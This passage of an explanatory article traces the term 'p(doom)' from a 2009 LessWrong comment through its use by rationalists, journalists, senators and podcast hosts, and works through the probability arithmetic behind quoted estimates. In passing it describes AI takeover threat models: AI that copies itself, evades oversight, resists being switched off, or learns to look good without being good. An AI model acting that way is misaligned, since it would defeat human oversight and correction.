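# "What's your p(doom)?": how journalists use personal probabilities of AI catastrophe

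## What the question asks and where it began

P(doom), pronounced "p doom", is a person's own estimate of the probability that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe for humanity. The notation comes from probability theory, where P(rain) means the probability of rain. The Axios article *Here's how AI could kill us all* describes the term as insiders' shorthand for "a best guess". People who work professionally on AI risk had been exchanging such guesses for more than a decade before reporters and podcast hosts began asking for them around 2023.

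The interview show Doom Debates has a regular segment titled "What's Your P(Doom)?". In *Justin Helps (@Primer on YouTube) is Worried about AI Takeover*, the host, Liron Shapira, puts the question to Justin Helps, whose YouTube channel explains biology and economics with animated blobs. Helps answers 70 percent by 2100, but only 5 percent by 2040. When Shapira asks whether AI would kill everyone if it became able to, Helps says he is "probably more like 95% doom". The three figures are compatible, but understanding why requires knowing what kind of number a p(doom) is.

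### A number for a belief

Some probabilities are frequencies. If 12 of the last 100 morning trains on a line ran late, a passenger can put the chance of a late train tomorrow at about 12 percent, and anyone who doubts her can check the log. She has no such log for whether her sister will take a job in another city, because the decision happens only once. She may still think her sister will probably go, and may say 70 percent if a friend presses her. That number is a subjective probability, which expresses how strongly someone believes a claim on a scale from 0 to 1, or from 0 to 100 percent. Her brother may say 40 percent without either of them having miscounted anything, because the two know different things about their sister and weigh them differently.

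Helps's 70 percent is a number of this sort, since there is no record of civilisations that built such machines from which to count how many survived. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, warn that people easily miss the difference. Most probabilities people see come from some grounded method, so even a guess seems methodical when it is given as a figure. They write that a government acting on a forecaster's odds owes people a reason, whereas someone quoting odds for the Kentucky Derby does not. They do not object to numerical forecasts in general, and Narayanan advises a project that collects them.

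One reason to put a number on a belief is that the number can be turned into a bet. If the passenger really thinks there is a 70 percent chance that her sister will move, she should consider 70 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the move happens. If she won't pay 60 cents, her belief is weaker than she claimed. This discipline appeals to rationalists, a subculture that grew up around the online writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky and the forum LessWrong. Its members try to correct common errors of reasoning, often by quantifying risks.

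Someone who bets on human extinction cannot collect if they win, so rationalists have arranged such bets by paying the pessimist first. One offered $100 immediately in return for $200 if the world had not ended in 100 years. Ignoring interest, the pessimist breaks even when 100 = 200 × (1 − p), that is, when his probability p of the world ending is 50 percent. But at 1 percent interest a year, $100 grows to about $270 in a century, so even someone with no fear of doom should take the money, and taking it is almost no evidence of what a person believes.

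Numbers also let people say how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. Suppose the passenger hears that her sister has been looking at flats in the other city, and judges this four times as likely if her sister plans to move as if she plans to stay. Under Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, she should multiply her odds by four. Odds of 70 to 30 become 280 to 30, which is about 90 percent. Rationalist culture celebrates a change of mind, as Shapira explained in *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!* when he congratulated the economist Noah Smith, who had returned to Doom Debates with a much higher number than before. The rule is exact, but the "four times" was the passenger's own judgment. For AI catastrophe, every input is a judgment of that kind, including the starting odds.

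The best reason to take a stranger's subjective probabilities seriously is a good track record. A forecaster is well calibrated if her probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 70 percent of the claims to which she gave 70 percent come true. Checking this takes many forecasts, because 70 percent may still have been a sensible estimate for a single event that didn't happen. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that many experts make forecasts too vague to check. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes Tetlock's remedy, which is to tie the forecast to something objective, set a deadline and wait. Harford notes that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is about the death of all humans. Survival is also a poor test, because a person who gave doom a 10 percent chance over the coming decade already thought survival nine times as likely.

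### Existential catastrophe and superintelligence

"Doom" usually means an existential catastrophe, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It covers human extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future or of most of its potential. A world in which people lived comfortably under machines they could never again overrule might therefore qualify, while a plague that killed billions might not if the survivors could rebuild. *Disambiguating Doom*, a LessWrong post that quotes Bostrom's definition, lists such a plague separately as "gigadeath". Speakers differ over which of these outcomes they mean by "doom".

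Axios sorts the usual fears about how AI would cause a catastrophe into two groups. People might use very powerful AI as a weapon, for instance to design a pathogen, or they might lose control of the AI, which would then copy itself, evade oversight and resist attempts to switch it off.

The fear of losing control mostly concerns superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. The psychologist Steven Pinker disputes that the idea makes sense, objecting that it treats intelligence as a single quantity that one can extrapolate from animals through dull and clever humans to machines. He sees an intelligent system as a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that can know only what observation and experiment have taught it. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, claims to need nothing more philosophical than the argument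 that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will surpass humans.

Alexander's reply seems enough to show that "more intelligent than" can be meaningful. It supports the claim that machines could surpass human intelligence, but doesn't establish by how much. Someone who sides with Pinker will tend to give a low p(doom) before even considering what a superintelligence would want.

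### A sceptic's comment in 2009

The earliest reported use is in a comment that a programmer, Tim Tyler, left on LessWrong on 25 May 2009. He was commenting on "This Failing Earth", a gloomy post in which Yudkowsky imagined many possible Earths and wondered whether ours was among the ones that fail. Tyler thought that humanity's position looked "pretty sweet". He observed that people who announced great dangers often had plans to save the world from them, and that the Doomsday Clock had stood at around five minutes to midnight for more than fifty years. Another commenter answered that the world now had plausible ways to end, unlike before. Tyler then wrote, "I was wondering why p(doom) has apparently been so consistently overestimated." He suggested that perhaps doom sells. The astronomer Martin Rees had put a probability of 0.5 in his book *Our Final Century*, and people had paid attention.

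The first person on record to write "p(doom)" thought other people's estimates were too high. He was not writing about AI in particular. His examples were Rees, whose book covers many dangers, and Al Gore, whose subject was the climate.

Tyler's comment is the earliest use of the term that anyone has found, but the claim that he coined it in its present sense, with AI as the cause, is less well supported. L'Express, in *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité*, repeats the claim of first use from a 2023 New York Times article, which traced the term to a Boston programmer, and names Yudkowsky as the man who later made it popular. The French verbs are in the conditional, which French newspapers use for what they have not confirmed themselves, and that caution seems about right. LessWrong comments survive with their dates, while private email and dinner conversation mostly do not, and any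 student of statistics could have written "P(doom)". Tyler did not explain the expression, but a reader who knew the notation would not have needed an explanation, so the lack of one is little evidence that others were already using it.

The link to AI is plain in another LessWrong thread, where a commenter called Tim, very probably Tyler again, criticised the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Yudkowsky had co-founded. One opponent took him to mean that the talk of doom was a trick to make money, and objected that it was a hopeless one, since charities for earthworms probably raised more. Tim rejected that summary. He argued that people with the highest estimates of p(DOOM) are the ones likely to start organisations to prevent it, and that donors then give in proportion to how large p(DOOM) seems, so the organisations have a reason to promote a large value. Someone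 replied that such groups were indeed a biased source, but that humanity was too ignorant to get a stable estimate from anywhere else either.

Rationalists and AI researchers kept using the expression as shorthand and as a dark joke. The humor comes from putting the comic-book word "doom" in statistical notation.

### What the number did among insiders

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and a supporter of the Singularity Institute, gave such an estimate seriously in a May 2011 conversation with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In the transcript from GiveWell (2011), Karnofsky doubts that anyone can usefully build safety tools for a technology that does not exist yet, which he compares to trying to design Facebook before the Internet. Tallinn replies "True", then puts the probability of "us dying from an AGI disaster" in double digits (AGI, artificial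 general intelligence, is AI that can do any mental task a person can). He compares himself to a man with a terminal disease who is trying to save his life and has stopped caring about improving it. He argues that even if this is the wrong time to build tools, doing nothing is worse.

Tallinn has conceded the objection but kept his conclusion, which makes sense given the estimate. Someone who puts the danger at a tenth of a percent can reasonably wait for a better moment, but at 10 percent or more, even early and clumsy work starts to seem worthwhile. Without the estimate, the two men could have kept arguing about Facebook.

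Others used the number in calculations. One LessWrong commenter assumed that AI had a 1 percent chance of wiping out humanity within 100 years, and that spending $10 million a year, in 2010 dollars, would cut that risk by a tenth. Over the century, that is $1 billion to reduce the risk by one tenth of a percentage point. He estimated that this would save about a million lives on average, at $1,000 each, which he thought was comparable to the most efficient ordinary charities. With seven billion people alive, his assumptions actually give a figure closer to seven million lives, which makes the case stronger than he claimed. Readers can easily check the multiplication and, if they reject the result, see which of the two assumptions to dispute.

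The figures that Helps gave Shapira can be taken apart in the same spirit. Shapira splits his question into whether AI can kill everyone and whether, if it can, it will. The 95 percent answers the "will" half, and it is a conditional probability, the probability of one event on the assumption that another happens. Multiply the chance that AI becomes capable of killing everyone by the chance that it would then do so, and the result is the chance of doom:

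P(doom) = P(can) × P(will, if it can)

With 0.70 on the left and 0.95 on the right, P(can) by 2100 is about 0.74. For 2040, with 0.05 on the left, it is about 0.05. Helps gave these figures in conversation, so the second decimal shouldn't be taken as precise. He is nearly certain about what such an AI would do but doubts that it will arrive soon, which is where he would disagree with someone who expects doom within fifteen years. He finds today's coding tools impressive but "a long way from playing the universe like a video game", and the conversation then turns to timing.

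The New Yorker reported in March 2024 that "What's your p(doom)?" had become an opening line at Bay Area gatherings, along with "What are your timelines?", which asks when someone expects AI to reach various milestones. The magazine's reporter had gone to dinner at the home of Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, a nonprofit that studies where AI is heading. One guest, the cryptographer Paul Crowley, put his p(doom) at "well above eighty per cent". The others were wary of naming a figure. Grace would say only that hers was between 10 and 90 percent, and added that even 10 was unacceptably high.

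The argument that evening was more useful than the numbers. Crowley had already reduced the worry to two steps: people are building machines that might become vastly smarter than they are, and that seems dangerous. Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute, asked whether intelligence is dangerous in itself. Grace pointed out that mice seem to be doing fine in a world with elephants. The guests had found the step they disagreed on before anyone gave a percentage. Some insiders came to dislike the custom of asking for a number for similar reasons. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* quotes the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda complaining of a "social norm of asking for off-the-cuff numbers", which he thinks makes the numbers look more important than they are.

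The shorthand worked when speakers shared assumptions that they seldom spelled out. According to *Taboo p(doom)*, a LessWrong discussion, the standard arguments held that if humanity failed to get AI that carried out its considered wishes, extinction would almost certainly follow. "Doom" then needed no definition, since losing control was expected to lead to extinction. The same discussion reports that this has become less obvious, because AI systems somewhat like today's language models might take over the future and leave humanity alive. Years earlier, when someone in Tim's thread brought up the chance of success, Tim replied that they should first make sure they meant the same thing by "success", since otherwise comparing values would be pointless. Regulars on LessWrong could often skip that check. *Stop talking about p(doom)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks people who work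 on AI risk to drop the term because the subject has reached a mainstream audience who cannot know which doom the speaker has in mind.

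## How the press and podcasts took the question up

That wider audience began to see p(doom) figures in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Eisikovits (2023), a philosopher who studies the ethics of technology, wrote in early July that executives and AI safety researchers had been offering "P(doom)" predictions "for the past few months". He mentioned the predictions in *The ‘existential danger’ from AI isn’t like an atomic bomb* while describing a sharp rise in anxiety about AI.

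Journalists were giving figures too. A.Team's *What's Your P(doom) Number?*, a June 2023 newsletter for technology workers, opens with the 5 percent given by Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times. Further down, it gives the 20 to 30 percent of Ajeya Cotra, who researched the risks of advanced AI professionally. A figure of 5 percent given without explanation can seem to fit almost any worrying remark. The newsletter presents Roose's as in line with a warning from Matt Clifford, an adviser to the British prime minister, about biological and cyber attacks using the AI models that would exist in two years. But the quoted warning contains no probability, and Clifford was describing threats that could kill "many humans – not all humans".

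A much longer treatment, ABC News' *AI's dark in-joke* (2023), came in mid-July from Background Briefing, an investigative programme of Australia's public broadcaster. Within the piece, p(doom) moves from in-group talk to an interview question. The piece first reports that experts have lately been asking each other "What's your p(doom)?" A few paragraphs later, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gives the programme his own answer, about 20 percent, under a subheading announcing that a "godfather of AI" gives his p(doom).

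By the autumn, people with no professional reason to hold an estimate were being asked the question too. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the American regulator for competition and consumer protection, gave an estimate of about 15 percent on Hard Fork, Roose's technology podcast with Casey Newton. She had just toured Silicon Valley to hear from start-ups. Y Combinator's *FTC Chair Lina Khan on AI regulation, startup acquisitions, and more* (2023) dates the trip to the week before 7 November.

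### Two days in December

On 6 December 2023 the Times published Roose's article tracing the term to a Boston programmer, under the headline "Silicon Valley Confronts a Grim New A.I. Metric". The term was new to most Times readers, though Tyler's comment was fourteen years old. "Metric" was not a very good fit either, since a metric is normally something that somebody has measured. The article was well timed, because OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, less than three weeks earlier, and many outsiders suspected a quarrel over safety. Emmett Shear, who ran the company for a few days in Altman's absence, had publicly put his p(doom) at 5 to 50 percent.

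The question came up in the United States Senate on the same day, 6 December. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, was holding a series of meetings at which senators heard from AI experts, and that morning's session dealt with long-term risks and "doomsday scenarios". According to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023), he began by asking all the participants for their p(doom). Their answers varied widely, and some declined to give one.

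The evidence for this is good, though not complete. Axios relied on people who were in the room, one of whom called the moment "kind of surreal" and asked not to be named. Schumer confirmed that the subject had come up but would not give his own number. The question does not appear in his prepared remarks, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement Eighth AI Insight Forum* (2023), in which he promised a discussion "in concrete and sober terms" and asked the experts to avoid clumsy analogies. But the remarks indicate that he spoke first, so he could easily have added the question on the spot. He told reporters afterwards that some participants were less alarmed than he had expected. He may have been referring to their numbers, which he is not otherwise known to have used.

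Explainers followed within a day. Business Insider's *What's your (p)doom?* (2023) quoted the Times and introduced the term as new slang. The writer described p(doom) as a score out of 100, on which 5 means a 5 percent chance of doom, and gave a personal score of "very low — maybe 0.05". The writer was optimistic because humans had invented an alcoholic seltzer and then a version of it without the alcohol. On the article's scale, 0.05 means one chance in 2,000. On the usual probability scale, from 0 to 1, it means one in 20, the same 5 percent that the article offers as an example of a low score. The article doesn't make clear which scale the writer meant.

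Sources disagree on the date of Fast Company's *P(doom) is AI's latest apocalypse metric* (2023). Some references give 12 July, which would put it just ahead of the Australian programme and almost five months ahead of the Times, while a summary of the article gives 7 December. The later date must be right, because the article includes the 10 to 25 percent range that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave to the podcaster Logan Bartlett in October. Someone probably misread 7/12 as 12 July. The American explainers therefore appeared within two days of each other, just after the Times article and months after ABC's report.

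Fast Company also promised to show readers how to calculate their own score, and reported an average of 40 from a survey of AI engineers. By this point, one short article could give readers a definition of p(doom), a range of famous people's numbers and an invitation to come up with their own.

Other outlets then repeated the figures without going back to the people who had given them. Breitbart retold the Times article in February 2024. Valuetainment, a media company that grew out of a business channel on YouTube, ran many of the same figures that year. It correctly reported that Shear had put his assessment "as high as 50 percent", but left out that his range started at 5 percent. Valuetainment also claimed that some people in Silicon Valley accept p(doom) as a legitimate guideline for research and policy. Schumer's meeting comes closest to an example, but nobody has reported that the answers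 given there guided any policy.

Errors about where a number came from can last longer. In *AI p(doom) Debate Ranges From Superintelligence to Human Extinction*, an explainer for the trade site eWeek, Crouse (2025) credited Amodei's 10 to 25 percent estimate to an interview with Liron Shapira of Doom Debates. The range was correct, but the interviewer was Bartlett. A reader who wanted to know what Amodei was asked, and what he thought he was estimating, would have looked in the wrong show.

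### A fixture on podcasts

The question became more of a fixture on podcasts than in newspapers. The hosts of Hard Fork have their own numbers. Newton's is 5 percent, and Roose, who was at 5 percent in June 2023, is now listed at 5 to 15 percent. Reporters do not usually answer the questions they ask. A political correspondent who asks a senator how she will vote on a bill does not announce how he would vote. But people who ask for someone's p(doom) at a party can expect to be asked for their own, and the hosts seem to have brought that custom to the show. It makes the exchange friendlier and a refusal more awkward. A host who gives his number first may also pull the guest's answer towards it.

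A year after the Times article, Hard Fork could make a joke that relied on listeners already knowing the question. In December 2024 Roose and Newton told listeners that existential doom had been on everyone's mind at an AI conference they had just attended, and the episode's title included "What's Your P(Dyson Sphere)?" A Dyson sphere is an imagined structure built around a star to capture its energy, and is a popular image of a future that has gone extremely well.

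In June 2025, the computer scientist Lex Fridman, who hosts a podcast of very long interviews, asked Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, for his p(doom). Pichai didn't give a percentage, but Fridman put his own at about 10 percent. The exchange has its own chapter in the published transcript, labelled with the term "p(doom)".

Podcast chapter lists show where a host puts the question and how long the conversation stays on it. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The Case for Cautious AI Optimism, from the Consistently Candid podcast*, p(doom) is the last topic before the guest says where listeners can find him. It takes up about two and a half minutes of an interview that lasts an hour and three quarters. By then the guest has talked about interpretability research (attempts to work out what goes on inside an AI model), China and a possible pause in development, so his number can serve as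 a summary of views that listeners have already heard.

The question comes much earlier in *roon's Heroic Duty*, The Cognitive Revolution's rebroadcast of a Doom Debates episode with roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee. The chapter on roon's p(doom) lasts almost ten minutes and comes before the chapters on regulation, timelines and open-source AI, so the host can use the rest of the interview to investigate the number.

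Doom Debates has gone furthest in making the question a regular feature. Its segment title is also the show's tagline, and the chapter lists now print it with a trademark sign. Shapira has put the question to Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, who gave 12 percent, and to the machine learning professor David Duvenaud, who gave 85 percent. In an episode from the second half of 2026, he asks Sophie and Jess, two Hollywood producers who lost their jobs in animation and started a podcast about AI. He introduces them as "two normal, non-technical gals". Each spends five to six minutes on her own number, and towards the end the show's producer, Ori Nagel, gets the question too. Just before that, the four discuss having children, taking a high p(doom) as their premise.

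### What the question does for an interviewer

An interviewer who wanted to challenge Bengio on whether current training methods reward deception would need to know something about how developers train a model. Asking for his p(doom) takes three words and no preparation. It doesn't require a follow-up either, because a percentage sounds like a complete answer. An interviewer can put the same question to a regulator, a chief executive or an out-of-work producer. Because the replies come in the same unit, an editor can print them side by side, though they may not be estimates of the same thing.

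Answering the question also takes more commitment than answering most questions about risk. A person who says the dangers of AI are "serious" has ruled out very little. An AI researcher may call the risk from AI high, and a climate scientist may call the risk from warming high, without either meaning anything close to a one-in-three chance that everybody dies. A percentage makes the difference clear. People can resist the pressure to answer, as some did in Schumer's meeting and as Schumer did when a reporter asked him. But his refusal went into the story, and reporters usually get something they can use from the question even when nobody gives a number.

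A debate show's host can also ask the question at the start and end of an episode, which gives the show something close to a score. Shapira called one February 2026 episode "Destiny Raises His P(Doom) At The End", after his guest, the political streamer Destiny. Such a change is weak evidence that the arguments were good, since a guest who has just spent an hour with a friendly and very worried host may raise their estimate a little out of politeness.

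Shapira defends the segment, though he concedes that arguing over 30 percent versus 70 percent would waste a debate. He says an answer may show only whether the guest falls between 10 and 90 percent or is very confident one way or the other, which is about one bit of information, as much as a yes-or-no answer gives. But he considers it the most important bit, and reports that more than a third of his guests either give a figure outside that range, such as 0.1 percent, or get stuck on what a probability is. His best example is a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark, who answered above 90 percent, and the policy writer Dean Ball, who answered below 0.1 percent. Shapira thinks this gap accounts for most of their disagreement about policy.

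This is a reasonable defence of asking for the number early and then continuing the discussion. It seems right for the Tegmark and Ball debate, because two people that far apart on the danger would be unlikely to agree on what to do about it even if they shared every other value. It is a much weaker defence of interviews that drop the subject once the number is given. And if the number carries only one bit of useful information, the difference between Khan's 15 percent and Bengio's 20 percent is mostly noise, though it looks informative when the two are printed in a row.

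Those two answers also show what an interviewer gains by asking for reasons. Khan said 15 percent without explaining how she had reached it. Listeners did learn that the head of a federal agency would name a substantial figure in public rather than laugh the question off, which was worth knowing in November 2023. But a listener who thought 15 percent far too high or too low had no reasoning to argue with. Khan might have been thinking of lost control or of misuse, and a regulator would respond differently to each.

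Bengio gave ABC News his total and the three steps behind it: the chance that AI reaches human-level ability within a decade, the chance that AI or the people using it then turn it against humanity on a large scale, and the chance of holding off such attacks. The steps show which part of the estimate another guest's objection affects. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told the same programme that evolution has equipped humans to want things, whereas "machines don't have any wants". That counts against an AI attacking people on its own initiative, which is half of Bengio's second step. The objection doesn't address the other half, misuse by people, which Walsh said was his main worry. He also wanted a pause on releasing the technology to the public.

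The two men disagree about a fairly specific point, but both think the industry is moving too fast. If the programme had asked each for a single percentage, its audience would probably have seen them as an optimist and a pessimist.

Explaining the reasons behind a p(doom) figure takes time or space. ABC had a long feature, and used much of it to explain how a system trained on people's approval might learn to look good without being good. A columnist rounding up a dozen celebrities' figures has perhaps a line for each. The question suits this kind of round-up best, but the format leaves the least room for the reasoning that would make the answers useful.

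### How standard it became

Claims that everyone is asking the question are easy to find. In *The doom scale*, a column for the Israeli business site Calcalist, Levin recalls hearing "So what's your p-doom?" soon after she joined a conversation at a house party in San Francisco. She says she has heard it many times in almost a year of working at an AI start-up there. Her evidence is first-hand, but like the New Yorker's, it concerns parties where most of the guests work in technology.

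As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a count of how often interviewers ask for a p(doom), whether from news archives, podcast transcripts or search data. The case that the question became standard rests on examples like the ones above, which people mostly find by searching for the term. That search will find many interviews that include the question, no matter how many leave it out. A fairer test would take all the interviews that a few programmes ran with AI executives in a given year and count how many included it. For some podcasts, the chapter lists would make this possible in an afternoon.

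Editors do not explain terms they expect readers to know, so the way writers introduce "p(doom)" is some guide to how familiar it was. The Spectator's *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* opens by asking readers for their p(doom), then immediately explains it as a "pseudo-scientific" way to state a belief. Crouse was still defining the term for readers of a technology site in June 2025. Hard Fork had used the question in an episode title six months earlier, so its audience evidently already knew the term. At most, the evidence shows that the question became routine on podcasts about AI, while general news outlets used it occasionally and continued to treat it as a curiosity.

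Counting the term would also miss interviews in which someone asks for the number in ordinary words. In September 2025, Amodei told Axios that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", and the headline quoted him without using "p(doom)". In September 2026, after a researcher left Anthropic with a warning about human extinction, CNBC's headline gave a figure of more than 10 percent, also without the term.

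## What the question leaves undefined

The figure in CNBC's headline came from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that his "more than 10 percent" referred to human extinction within the next decade. The 25 percent from Amodei, his chief executive, came with no date and referred to things going "really, really badly," which could include outcomes short of extinction. Hubinger may well be the more worried of the two despite his lower number, but it isn't possible to tell from the published figures.

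Anyone who answers with a single percentage has decided, usually without saying so, what counts as doom, what period the number covers, what has to happen first, how big a part AI must play, and how far to defer to people who disagree.

### Which outcome

Extinction is the easiest outcome to define. An AI takeover is a different event, and people could survive it. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training chatbots on human feedback, uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems, rather than humans, decide what happens on Earth, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026).

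Lost potential is harder to define. A comment on *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a hypothetical immortal dictator who rules with AI's help for a thousand years, after which humanity gets another chance. Because the loss isn't permanent, this scenario falls outside Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe, though many people would still call it doom.

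The choice of outcome can make two people look further apart than they are. When Buterin gave Doom Debates his p(doom) of 12 percent, he also gave at least 9 percent for extinction by 2050, which is about three-quarters of the total. A LessWrong commenter who worked out this share thought it was far too high. The commenter's own p(doom) was 60 percent, five times Buterin's, but only 10 percentage points of it were extinction by 2050, so the two almost agree on the chance of that outcome.

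A wider definition of doom gives a larger number, even from the same person. In November 2026, Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover over the next year closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). About a week earlier, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he had put the chance of AI with the wrong goals making normal life impossible within a year at perhaps 20 percent. That outcome includes people being dead or enslaved, but also collateral damage that might leave people alive and free but without electricity. Dir.bg's *Член на борда на OpenAI*, a Bulgarian news report, includes all three in its text but only death and enslavement in its headline.

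Reporters sometimes themselves choose which outcome a person's probability refers to. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) gave Amodei's 10 to 25 percent as the chance that AI "could destroy humanity". In September 2026, Axios gave the same range as the chance of "a catastrophic outcome".

### By when

Hubinger's figure covers ten years. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent for extinction, which he gave in December 2024, covers thirty. Comparing them requires an assumption about how the risk is spread over time, and the simplest is that it stays constant. If the risk in each decade is r, then the risk over n decades is:

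P(over n decades) = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

At 10 percent per decade, the chance of surviving a century is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35 percent, so the risk per century is about 65 percent. (The ten risks can't be added to get 100 percent, because each decade's risk applies only if humanity has survived the decades before it.) A risk of 10 percent per century is about 1 percent per decade. Two people who both answer "10 percent", one thinking of the next decade and the other of the next century, therefore differ about tenfold in their estimates of the next decade's risk. Hinton's range is equivalent to between 3.5 and 7 percent per decade, which is lower than Hubinger's estimate, although 10 to 20 percent sounds higher.

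The constant rate is an illustration, and probably a poor description of what anyone believes. Most people who worry about superintelligence think the danger is small until someone builds it and large soon afterwards. If humanity kept control through that period, the danger might fall again. An interviewer therefore can't work out a guest's figure for one period from their figure for another, and has to ask for each.

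Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. A constant risk of 4 percent a year would reach only 11.5 percent over three years. Reaching 15 percent requires nearly 6 percent in each of the second and third years, so he seems to have expected the danger to grow. This fits his view in the same statement that AI could automate AI research within several months to several years. He also warned that the figures were neither precise nor stable, so the exact rate of increase means little.

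Two months later, Christiano said the coming year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", which became "about 10%" in the headline of Constantin's article. He cited new evidence, including hundreds of mathematical results from AI systems, and had probably become more worried. But the 4 percent from September would also fit his remark, because 4 is proportionally closer to 10 than to 1. It is four times as large as 1, while 10 is only two and a half times as large as 4.

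### On what condition

Many estimates apply only if something else happens first. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI institute, gives 50 percent on the condition that someone creates superintelligence. To turn an answer of that kind into an unconditional one, the listener also needs the chance that the condition comes true:

P(doom) = P(built) × P(doom, if built) + P(not built) × P(doom, if not built)

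Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that somebody builds superintelligence by a given date, and a 50 percent chance of catastrophe if they do. If only superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, the unconditional probability is 0.40 × 0.50, or 20 percent. If weaker AI could also cause one, say with a probability of 5 percent if nobody builds superintelligence by that date, that adds 0.60 × 0.05, and the total is 23 percent.

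In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Christiano gave a 40 percent chance of advanced AI by 2040 and a 15 percent chance by 2030. Someone who shared those timelines and thought advanced AI, if built, had a 50 percent chance of causing catastrophe could honestly answer 50 percent, 20 percent by 2040 or 7.5 percent by 2030, depending on whether the question assumes the AI is built and what deadline it sets. This calculation assumes that the timelines and the risk refer to the same kind of machine, which interviews seldom establish.

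The calculation also works in reverse. In November 2026, Christiano told the same podcast that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slowed down. If he put the risk of takeover in that year at 10 percent, and takeover requires superintelligence, then he put the chance of takeover once superintelligence exists at about 30 percent. His estimate of the chance that it would eventually take over is probably higher, because a system finished in the eleventh month would have only a few weeks to do so before the year ended.

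Another common condition is that nobody does much to prevent the catastrophe. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, called takeover something like a coin flip if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. With realistic policy responses, he still considered the risk exceptionally high but hoped for better than a coin flip. A speaker who expects people to act can consistently give 50 percent if nobody does and a much lower figure overall. A headline that prints only the 50 percent presents a warning about inaction as an overall forecast.

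However, "nobody acts" is hard to define. Christiano had given a similar pair of figures in a 2023 LessWrong discussion, putting the chance that humans build AI systems that take over at 15 percent, or about 50 percent if there was no effort to avoid it. He called that condition seriously ambiguous. Companies have commercial reasons to stop their products from misbehaving, and it isn't clear whether their ordinary repairs count as an effort to prevent takeover. Another participant put the risk above 95 percent without an effective response from society, so almost all of that person's uncertainty about p(doom) was about how society would respond.

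Conditions can also explain an apparent contradiction within one document. Christiano wrote in his board statement that if people build superintelligence without better alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", which suggests a probability well above one half. His 15 percent estimate is in a footnote to the same statement that allows for superintelligence taking longer than three years, and for researchers making alignment more reliable before it arrives.

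### How much of it is AI's doing

Suppose two governments go to war because each fears that the other is about to build superintelligence, and one of them releases a virus that its scientists designed with an AI model's help. Humans made every decision, but without AI there might have been no war and no virus. Some people would include this in their p(doom), and others would count only a catastrophe that AI systems bring about themselves.

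Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, makes this distinction when he gives a number. In an October 2026 interview, he gave a range of 5 to 50 percent, depending on the definition of doom, and allowed for scenarios in which humans doom themselves and AI plays a causal role. Three and a half years earlier, Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) had listed him at 2 percent. Much happened in AI in between, and he may have become more worried. But a person could also move from 2 percent to a figure well inside that range just by starting to count wars in which AI plays a causal role.

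If AI ends up in most weapons, laboratories and government offices, it will play some causal role in almost any future disaster. A drawback of the broader definition is that p(doom) would then approach the probability of catastrophe from any cause.

### Whose judgment the number reflects

The passenger who gave her sister a 70 percent chance of moving has a brother who puts it at 40 percent. He knows their sister as well as she does, so she has reason to take his answer into account, even if she has no idea where his reasoning goes wrong. If she trusts his judgment as much as her own, she might settle on 55 percent. Her 70 percent is an own-view estimate, the number her own reasoning gives. The 55 percent is an all-things-considered estimate, which also accounts for the views of others who disagree.

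A person's own estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe can differ greatly from the estimate they reach after taking other people's opinions into account, because well-informed people disagree so widely. Hinton has given more than 50 percent as his own view, and 10 to 20 percent after considering what others think.

The all-things-considered number is usually the better guide for deciding what to do, because it uses more information. Few interviewers specify which number they want, but those collecting opinions have reason to ask for the own-view number. If ten guests have each moved towards what they think the other nine believe, their agreement is partly a result of that adjustment, and a listener who treats their answers as ten separate judgments will give the agreement too much weight.

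Even the label "all-things-considered", which Christiano gave his 4 and 15 percent in 2026, is ambiguous. In 2023, a reader asked whether his probabilities assumed that nobody would try to prevent the harm. He replied that they were all-things-considered estimates, which included people doing their best to prevent it. He meant that the estimates didn't assume inaction, not that they deferred to other people's opinions, and he may have meant the same thing in 2026.

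### Paul Christiano in the spring of 2023

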